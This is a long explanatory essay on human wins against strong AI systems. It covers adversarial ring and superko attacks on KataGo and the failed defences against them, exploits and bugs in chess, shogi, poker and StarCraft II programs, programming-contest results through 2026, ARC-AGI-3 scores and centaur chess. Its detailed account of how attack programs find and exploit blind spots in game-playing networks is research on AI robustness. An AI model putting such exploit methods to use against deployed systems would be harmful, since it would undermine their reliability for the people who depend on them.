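The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and the other programs with the flaw use the same design or probably do. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, in which every patch of the board can draw directly on every other patch. It reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attack program had never played it but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, a high score for a program that plays at a beginner's level. After retraining, the attack won 78% at 65,536 visits.

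*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust on ring positions than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable.

| Target | Attack | Attack's win rate, by target's visits | Attack's training, as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, mid-2022, no defence | Original ring | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
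| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final ring attack of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
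| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

(The last percentage is so high because the transformer itself had little training. The retraining alone took less computing than the transformer did.)

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, while the original attack had won nearly every game against the undefended network at that number of visits. But the most successful attacks still won a large share of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as the December 2023 and May 2024 networks need to be superhuman.

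The gift attack is the only one in the table that involves no ring. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids that recapture. The attacker's dead group then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. More search soon corrects this mistake, and after Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the same attack program lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

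Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert can also replicate the later attacks on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks and on the transformer. Pelrine reproduced attacks by hand for the study.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to add up its liberties along the whole chain of stones. Wu's first hypothesis, reported by Wang and colleagues, was that information travels around a ring of stones with no sign that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

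Measurements inside the network partly support this. When the researchers compared a position containing a ring with the same position after breaking the ring, a few groups of artificial neurons in layer 26 responded very differently across the entire board. Training on ring positions changed the same neurons. The error shows up in these neurons, but its cause may lie in earlier layers.

The transformer's defeat is evidence against blaming convolution, since a transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the more likely cause is training by self-play, or perhaps deep learning in general. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. Too little depth does not look like the main problem, because their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to keep track of.

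The rarity of rings in self-play seems to explain the weakness, but defences that supplied thousands of extra examples still failed. Wu attributes this to the enormous number of different fights that can involve a ring. The ring may be large or small, with or without an eye, the stones inside may be alive or dead, and each group may have any number of liberties. KataGo's self-play covers the same variety in normal fights reasonably well, but what it learns there does not carry over to rings. An attack program needs only one variety that KataGo misjudges, and once it has found one, it has little to gain from finding others.

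The results of the defences fit this account well. Each defended network learned to handle the attacks it had seen, then lost to a variant that looks almost the same to a human player. The account also explains why people find the defence so easy, since someone who understands capture can apply the idea to any ring.

The remaining candidate explanation is search depth. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later attacks by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave up an earlier theory about convolution and suggested that some of the new attacks push the collapse so many moves ahead that the network fails to detect the danger. Wu replied that this cannot be right for the gift attack, which needs only two or three moves. Switching the superko rule on or off hardly changes the network's outputs in that attack. The rule almost never matters in real games, and Wu guesses that the network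 has learned to ignore it even in the one shape where the rule decides the game. He added that the separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo, which the commenter had grouped with the gift attack, still captures a ring.

Depth helps explain why ring attacks work even against so much search. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made its losing mistake against an earlier version of the attack program. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. They then gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

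The fully trained attack program had learned to set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins at 1,600 visits. So search can make up for the network's error, but an attacker that trains against more search can make the capture harder for search to find in time.

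### The newest networks tested

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which the researchers did not test because they would have had to change their software. There appears to be no published attack on a network from 2025 or 2026. There is therefore good evidence that KataGo had the ring flaw up to mid-2024, but the claim that it still does is an extrapolation.

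The extrapolation is reasonable, because the attacks were not clearly getting harder. Retraining the ring attack against the May 2023 network took about 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor), and Wang and colleagues guessed that a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take around 10,000 GPU-days. A year later, starting from that retrained program, Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to win 75% of games against a stronger network that had practiced much more on rings. They stopped because of the cost, while the win rate was still rising.

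## Human wins in open matches and contests

People have won games against strong programs in public matches at chess, shogi, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and in 2025 one programmer beat an AI system in a world final. Unlike the researchers who attacked KataGo, people in such matches usually play under a time limit and set rules, with at most a copy of the program to practice against. Several of these wins came against a program that was no longer changing, and few of the winners ever played its successor.

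### Practice copies in chess and shogi

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion, played eight games in Bahrain against the engine Deep Fritz. The match ended 4–4, with two wins each and four draws. Kramnik won the second and third games with anti-computer tactics. Engines of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead, so he avoided sharp fights and built up slow advantages whose effects lay beyond that limit. In the sixth game he instead sacrificed a piece for an attack, and the engine found a sound defence. Kramnik resigned, though later analysis suggests the position was drawn.

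Kramnik had better conditions than Kasparov had in 1997. The programmers froze the engine's code before the match, and he practised against a copy for several months. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. His two wins show what a champion could do after long study of one unchanging opponent. Four years later, a newer version of Deep Fritz beat him 4–2, and he did not win a game.

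Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Teams of professionals lost to programs in 2013 and 2014. In March and April 2015, five professionals each played one game against a different program and won the match 3–2. As in Bahrain, the programmers had handed over practice copies and could not change the programs afterwards.

Only one of the three wins, Saito Shintaro's against Apery, was an ordinary game. Nagase Takuya's game against Selene ended because of a bug. He gave check with a bishop and chose not to promote it, which a player almost never has reason to do. Selene's code did not handle that choice, so the program left its king in check and lost for making an illegal move. Nagase had found the bug while practicing, though he seems to have been winning anyway.

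Akutsu Chikara used a known trap against AWAKE. He left a gap in his camp that led the program to drop a bishop where he could later capture it. An amateur had already beaten AWAKE this way at a public event with a prize of a million yen, but the rules did not let the developer fix the program, and he resigned the game after 21 moves. Two years later, in a successor to the series, the program ponanza won both its games against Sato Amahiko, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. The organisers then ended the contests.

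### Libratus and its nightly repairs

The poker program Libratus, by contrast, changed during its match. In January 2017 its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, entered it against four leading professionals in 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played over 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino. Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, and all four professionals lost to it.

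The professionals did find weak spots. A no-limit player can bet almost any amount, but Libratus had computed its strategy for the early betting rounds in advance, using only certain bet sizes. It treated any other bet as one of the nearby sizes in its strategy, which can lose money. The professionals compared notes and tried odd bet sizes to find out where this happened. Overnight, another part of the program picked out sizes that they had used often and that were far from those already in the strategy. It computed replies to them on a supercomputer and added these to the strategy. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, complained that each weakness they found had disappeared by the next day.

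Libratus played no part of the match without repairs, so nobody knows how much they added to its margin. The method had a clear advantage over training against particular opponents, because it filled each gap with close to unexploitable play and so was unlikely to open another. KataGo's developers could not fix gaps this way, since ring fights vary far more than the bet sizes that poker players commonly use.

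### One game of StarCraft II

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies all at once, and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in private matches in December 2018. MaNa won the live rematch on 24 January 2019.

MaNa beat an AlphaStar prototype that was newly limited to a movable camera and had trained for only seven days. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits his win to careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals, which overpowered the program's massed Stalkers. One reader objected that the headline combined the results of two different systems. AlphaStar had won all ten games when it could view the whole map and lost the only game it played with a camera.

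Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, offers three possible causes of the loss. The prototype may have handled the camera badly, it may have needed more training, or all the versions may have had obvious flaws, one of which MaNa found on the sixth attempt. Korzekwa favours the first two. The prototype seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and it had trained for only about as long as the versions that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the versions that beat MaNa.

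On the other hand, MaNa won by harassing the program, which managed its units badly. Similar failures appeared after July 2019, when DeepMind began entering AlphaStar anonymously in the public European rankings, with a camera and tighter speed limits. Korzekwa describes games in which the suspected AlphaStar accounts walled themselves into their own bases or stuck to a failing plan. Even so, the accounts reached the top 200 players in the region. One game isn't enough to show which explanation is right, or to estimate closely how often MaNa would have won. By the usual 95% standard, one win in one game is compatible with any winning chance above about 2.5%.

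AlphaStar's ten wins are hard to interpret too. DeepMind argued that they came from better decisions, since the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Korzekwa looked instead at five-second bursts and found that in every game against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more during combat, without wasted clicks. In 15 replays of professional games, he found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. He concludes that speed probably decided the match. If so, the December games made AlphaStar look better at planning than it was, and MaNa's win in January was less surprising than it seemed.

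### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five, a program that controlled a whole team, lost to professionals at the game's 2018 world championship. After training with eight times as much computing, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games on 13 April 2019. Two games are weak evidence of how much better it was than OG, since a team with a 30% chance of winning each game would lose both about half the time.

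OpenAI (2019) opened the program to the public for four days, 18–21 April, to find out whether clever strategies could beat the full team. The company already knew that such strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the program would handle badly. OG had already tried and failed to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

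*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI's program, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. That gives the program a winning rate of 99.4%, but OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that players quit before the game proper began. The program lost about 1% of the 4,117 games that people finished. The games used only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once, so they did not test the program on the full game.

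The repeat winners are the most interesting, because one win in thousands of games could be luck. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits one team with ten wins and three others with three in a row. These figures don't quite match those from Berner and colleagues, since 29 winning teams, including these four, would need at least 44 wins. Perhaps some players changed teams. Still, one team is unlikely to have won ten games by chance against a program that lost 1% of its finished games, unless the team played hundreds of games in four days.

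OpenAI never gave that team a harder test, and had announced before the event that it was retiring the program from competition. In May and June 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a new version from scratch, which beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. That result doesn't show whether the new version still had the weakness that the ten-win team was using. KataGo's newer networks also beat the older ones, but they still lost to the ring attack.

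There is good evidence that people find flaws the developers missed when they have months with a frozen copy, as Kramnik and the shogi professionals did, or when thousands of them try at once. There is weaker evidence that the wins stop once developers can change the system. Libratus is the most direct example, because its developers repaired it during the match. In chess and shogi the later programs were stronger all round, so their wins don't show that anyone had fixed the old flaws, and in Dota 2 nobody checked.

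### The AtCoder finals of 2025

In programming contests, unlike these games, contestants face a new task each time and cannot study their opponent's habits. AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds a yearly world final with a heuristic division, where nobody expects a perfect answer and the best approximate one wins. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 final and entered its own model, which competed without human help against 12 invited finalists.

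The finalists had ten hours, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 16 July. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) specifies one problem and a wait of at least five minutes between submissions. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now says former OpenAI employee admitting hes barely* (2025) adds that all entrants had to use identical hardware. These conditions were far more equal than those in StarCraft II, although only the human entrants could get tired.

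The task in AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning* was to write a program that guides 10 to 100 robots to their destinations on a 30-by-30 grid. Before the robots move, the program may add walls and sort the robots into groups. Each command then moves either one robot or a whole group by one cell, and the aim is to use as few commands as possible. Walls can help because a robot that runs into one stays put while the rest of its group moves on. The program has two seconds for each layout, and each robot that does not end at its destination adds a penalty of 100 times its remaining distance.

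AtCoder ran each final program on 2,000 fresh layouts. If $y_i$ is an entrant's total of commands and penalties on layout $i$, and $m_i$ is the lowest total that anyone achieved there, the entrant's score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2000} \operatorname{round}\!\left(10^9\,\frac{m_i}{y_i}\right).$$

An entrant with the best result on every layout would therefore score two trillion. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won with 1,812,272,558,909, against 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's model. Dębiak's lead was about 9.5%. His average ratio to the best result was 0.906, and the model's was 0.827.

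The model led for most of the day. It briefly lost the lead and won it back before Dębiak passed it near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* reports that the AtCoder administrator Yoichi Iwata thought the model was excellent at raw optimisation but weaker at inventing creative approaches.

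Dębiak won by writing a better program for the same task, not by finding a flaw in the model, so his win differs in kind from Nagase's and Akutsu's. He did know the field from the inside, having worked at OpenAI and co-written the OpenAI Five paper. The 2,000 layouts leave little doubt that his program was better, but they all come from one problem on one day. The model also only just counts as a strong system, since it beat 11 of the 12 finalists but lost to Dębiak.

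### Programming contests since then

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, an AI system won a four-hour contest in AtCoder's regular heuristic series. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the company's ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 people. The agent made 4,773 calls to language models from OpenAI and Google, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for such models. Afterwards he judged that people had still made better initial plans, and that the agent had made up for this with an enormous amount of trial and error. The win was the agent's first after many attempts, and its overall record would have placed it only 66th among active contestants.

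The next world final came in July 2026, and AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's system. AtCoder spread the contest over two days with a break at night (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers also chose a problem meant to favour people. OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

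OpenAI also entered the algorithm division, where a solution must be exactly right to score. A year earlier, its models had not been good enough to compete there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. The maximum was 8,300, based on the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). The system had no internet access. It spent hours on the two hardest problems but solved both, while no human solved more than one of them.

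A second developer had a similar result within weeks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for secondary-school programmers. Under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. Understanding AI thinks the July final was probably the last in which people had a realistic chance against the top systems, and the olympiad result makes that more likely. Contest problems are scored automatically, so developers can readily use the scoring to train their systems. Dębiak's advantage lasted a year at most, and it ended because the systems had become better at programming in general, without anyone having to fix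 a particular weakness.

People can still compete by preparing an AI agent before a contest. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible, with no limits on the use of AI. The organiser whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the designers included far more components in the 2026 edition than before because they expected AI tools to help teams cope. In *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, laiso (2026) reports that the winner, an engineer known as kawasy, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code run for all eight hours without stepping in. Kawasy had spent more than three months building and testing the agent's instructions, tools and checks, partly on problems from earlier years. Other teams also used Claude Code and similar agents, so access to a strong agent does not by itself explain the win, and laiso thinks the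 preparation mattered most.

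## Chess positions, poker solvers and puzzles that machines misjudged

AtCoder's organisers chose a problem for their 2026 final that they hoped would favour people, but people still lost. Chess players and puzzle designers have gone further, looking for or building problems that people can solve and machines can't. Such a problem shows that machines have a weakness but not how often it matters, and developers can work on the problem once it is public.

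### Fortresses and the search horizon

A fortress is a chess position that the weaker side can hold forever, because the opponent cannot break through and the defender always has a harmless move. The game ends in a draw, at the latest after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

A person recognises a fortress by reasoning about all future moves at once. A chess engine searches move by move to a limited depth and scores the positions it reaches. If $e(x)$ is the score of position $x$ from White's side, the value after a search of depth $d$ is

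$$V_0(x) = e(x), \qquad V_d(x) = \max_{x'} V_{d-1}(x')$$

when White is to move, where $x'$ runs over the positions one move away, with a minimum in place of the maximum when Black is to move. The score depends heavily on material (a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop three). In a fortress the material need never change, so $V_d$ hardly changes either. The fifty-move draw can be 100 half-moves away, beyond the depth that the engine reaches. Engines also count repeated positions as draws, but the stronger side can put off repetition for a long time by shuffling its pieces into new arrangements.

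The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example, which his new institute publicised in March 2017. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Black's extra material is worth about 29 pawns. Frederic Friedel reports in ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) that the engine Fritz 13 rated Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and that Houdini 5, searching 34 half-moves ahead, rated Black 24.91 pawns ahead.

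White, to move, can draw easily. Black's queen, rooks and pawns are all blocked in, and the black king cannot move because the pawn on c6 guards b7. Only Black's three bishops can move. They are all on dark squares and the four white pawns are on light ones, so the bishops can never capture a pawn. If the white king stays on light squares, they can never give check. White just keeps moving the king on those squares, leaves the c6 pawn where it is and doesn't capture a rook, which would free Black's other pieces.

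More search did little to help the engines. In zenpawn's thread *Penrose Puzzle* on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Dann Corbit posted a log in which one engine's score stayed at −27.98 from depth 17 to depth 63, by which time it had examined 592 million positions. A user in the same thread did get a score of 0.00 from another engine, after stepping it forwards and backwards through some moves.

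Penrose hoped the puzzle would help show what separates human minds from computers. Crew (2017) quotes him as saying that a chess computer "just assumes a black win", while a person quickly sees that this is wrong. The programmer H. G. Muller replied on the forum that a simple check of which pieces block which would reduce the problem to three bishops against a king, and that a computer could work out every such position in about a tenth of a second. Muller is right that the puzzle exposes a shortcut in how people write chess engines and is not evidence of a limit on computers.

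Datta points out in *CHESS#1244* that an engine playing White will find the right moves and draw even though it rates its own position as lost. Friedel preferred a study he had published in 1992, in which White is eight pawns behind and can draw only by giving up more material. Engines in 2017 chose the wrong plan in that position and lost.

A wrong score can also affect whether an engine lets its opponent build a fortress. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, playing White, rated its position as practically a certain win. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew after 132 moves. Any strong player could have seen that White had no way in, but the opponent that took advantage was another engine. Stockfish still won the match. The article also reports that by the following month a version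 of Leela had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 at fast chess while starting every game a knight down. An engine can therefore have this weakness with almost no effect on its results against people.

### AlphaZero and the Penrose set

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues investigated why AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, fails on such positions. They assembled 53 positions, called the Penrose set, from two of Penrose's puzzles, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. A program passed if its estimate of the result was within 0.25 of the correct value, on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. It did not have to find a good move. The researchers cite a chess article, not a test of their own, for the claim that people can solve most such positions.

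A lightly trained AlphaZero passed 3.64% of the set. When the researchers started its practice games from the test positions, without showing it the answers, it passed 96.23%. They then trained it on 36 positions and tested it on the other 17. It got 15 right when the positions were split at random, but two when the test positions were Penrose's original and its variations and the training positions included none of that family. The program had learned particular blockades and their close variations, but very little about fortresses in general. KataGo's training on ring positions had much the same result.

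To address this, the researchers built a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one neural network. During training, nine of them earned an extra reward for reaching positions unlike those the others reached. In testing, each player searched the position separately, and a fixed rule chose among their answers. The next table compares the fully trained team with a fully trained ordinary AlphaZero and with three conventional engines that had 20 minutes per position. The second set contains 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines.

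| Program | Penrose set | Enthusiasts' hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% | 73.9% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 87.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Diverse team, answer chosen by the rule | 49.7% | 77.6% |
| Diverse team, if any player was right | 54.7% | 84.2% |

Diversity helped much more on the enthusiasts' puzzles than on the fortresses. The last row shows what the team could have scored if a verifier had picked out the right answers.

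Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses. With 20 minutes it got only about one more position right than Stockfish 15, but with two minutes it scored 54.5% to Stockfish's 42.3%. Corbit guessed on the forum that such code would make an engine weaker overall, which would explain why most programmers leave it out.

Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2025 or 2026 engine on the same set. The game against Leela shows that Stockfish could still misjudge a fortress in 2025, but it doesn't show how often this happened. The claim that engines still have this weakness in 2026 is an extrapolation.

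### Poker and the right answer to a smaller game

A chess engine that scores a fortress as a win has given a wrong answer to the question it was asked. A poker solver can give the right answer to a simplified question, and people can then profit from whatever the simplification left out. (Solvers of a different kind, for optimisation problems, have improved on packings that AI systems found.)

The two-player no-limit hold'em that Libratus played has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to list. The user of a typical solver therefore specifies a smaller game, with a few permitted bet sizes, fixed stacks of chips and a list of the hands that each player might hold. The solver plays this game against itself over and over. At each decision point it keeps a running total $R(a)$, called the regret, of how much better it would have done by always choosing action $a$. In the next round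 it chooses $a$ with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),\,0)},$$

or at random if no regret is positive. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its play. Exploitability in the simplified game therefore falls towards zero, but exploitability in real poker may stay large.

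A small example shows why. A person is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and may bet once. The program holds a hand that beats only the worthless one, and may call or fold. If the person bets $b$ times the pot, bluffing breaks even when the program calls with probability $1/(1+b)$. If the solver's game allowed only a pot-sized bet, the program calls half the time, and the person can make 0.75 of a pot on average.

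Now suppose the person may also bet half a pot or two pots, and the program treats both as the one size it knows.

| Bet, in pots | Program's call rate | Correct call rate | Person's average from a bluff | Person's average from the unbeatable hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.50 | 2.00 |

The person should bluff with the small bet and make the large bet with the unbeatable hand. This wins 1.125 pots on average, compared with about 0.83 against an opponent who responds correctly to every bet size. The solver's strategy was correct for the game it solved.

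The solver's answer also assumes an opponent who plays well. If the opponent in the original one-bet game never folds, the equilibrium strategy still makes 0.75 of a pot, while a person who notices and stops bluffing makes 1.0. But if the opponent adjusts by folding to every bet, that person makes only 0.5.

Published measurements suggest that most of the programs' weakness comes from simplifying the game. In limit hold'em the rules fix the bet sizes, and in 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta solved the two-player version without simplifying it. No opponent can win more than about 0.001 big blinds per hand from their strategy. The no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested a year later lost several big blinds per hand. The comparison is rough because the two games differ in more than their betting rules. The no-limit programs also lost to a program that could look up their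 strategies, and nobody has measured how much the professionals won from the gaps they found in Libratus.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the puzzles in the ARC-AGI series are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the second version in May 2025. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

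The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the player has to work out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it. The foundation made 25 of the games public and kept the other 110 private for testing.

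At launch, people could solve every game, and no leading model scored above 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished at the first attempt. Some people could therefore solve each game, but a typical participant would not have finished them all.

The score also depends on efficiency. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, but a model that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, with human efficiency, still earns 6.7% for that game. The models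 at launch were therefore failing to finish most levels, not just finishing them slowly.

Other programs did better even before the launch. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the states it has visited and the actions it has yet to try, without any learning. On a preview of six games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on leading language models. A specialised program could therefore already close part of the gap at launch between people and general-purpose models.

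| Model | Date listed, 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

(Zvi Mowshowitz reported the two standard scores from November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.)

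The two OpenAI models got their highest scores because of an adapted setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found in July that this kind of change made a large difference to GPT-5.6, as it describes in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago.

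ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

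Developers can train their models to do well on a published test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, over millions of examples. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code matching numbers to colours while solving one of the puzzles, although its instructions neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC. For the third version, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones so that such practice would be less useful. The scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from practice on similar games and how much from better general reasoning.

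The yearly ARC Prize contest shows how fast people can catch up when they build systems for a published test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the second version in 2026, and that the best score rose to 91.25% from 24.03% a year earlier. The winner on the third version scored 72.56%. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

People still cost less. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

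## Human and computer teams in chess, 1998 to 2026

People no longer beat the best chess engines in ordinary games, but for some years a person using an engine seems to have played better than an engine alone. Chess has the longest record of this "centaur" advantage and its decline. In games lasting an hour or two, the advantage had probably gone by 2017. In correspondence chess, almost every game between leading players now ends in a draw, so it is hard to tell whether the people still contribute anything.

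### Kasparov's lesson

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what he called advanced chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer beside him. They could consult the engine Fritz 5 in four of the six games and a database of past games in the other two. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in tactics. The result suggests that an engine helps the weaker player more. It can't show whether a person improves an engine, because no engine played alone.

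Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, allowed any mix of people and programs. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large online freestyle events, the PAL/CSS tournaments, from 2005 to 2008. Grandmasters with engines entered the first one, but two American amateurs won it, playing as ZackS and running several ordinary computers at once. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant skill in getting the computers to look deeply at the right positions.

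One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, and the evidence from later events was mixed. An entry built on Hydra, a special-purpose chess computer, won the second. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, won the third and the sixth. The seventh winner, Anson Williams, fits Kasparov's account better. According to a reader's comment under *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Williams was an ordinary club player without a computer. So a centaur didn't need to be good at chess, but good hardware and a close knowledge of engines helped a lot.

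### What the person did

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four things a person could add to a chess engine. The person could tell the engine which lines to ignore, decide when a move deserved more time, and prepare traps for an opponent whose program played known openings. The person could also run several engines, see where they disagreed, and have them search those positions more deeply. Cowen thought this fourth contribution would last longest. But he added that as programs improve, people have to search deeper to find a serious disagreement, and have less idea which program to trust when they find one.

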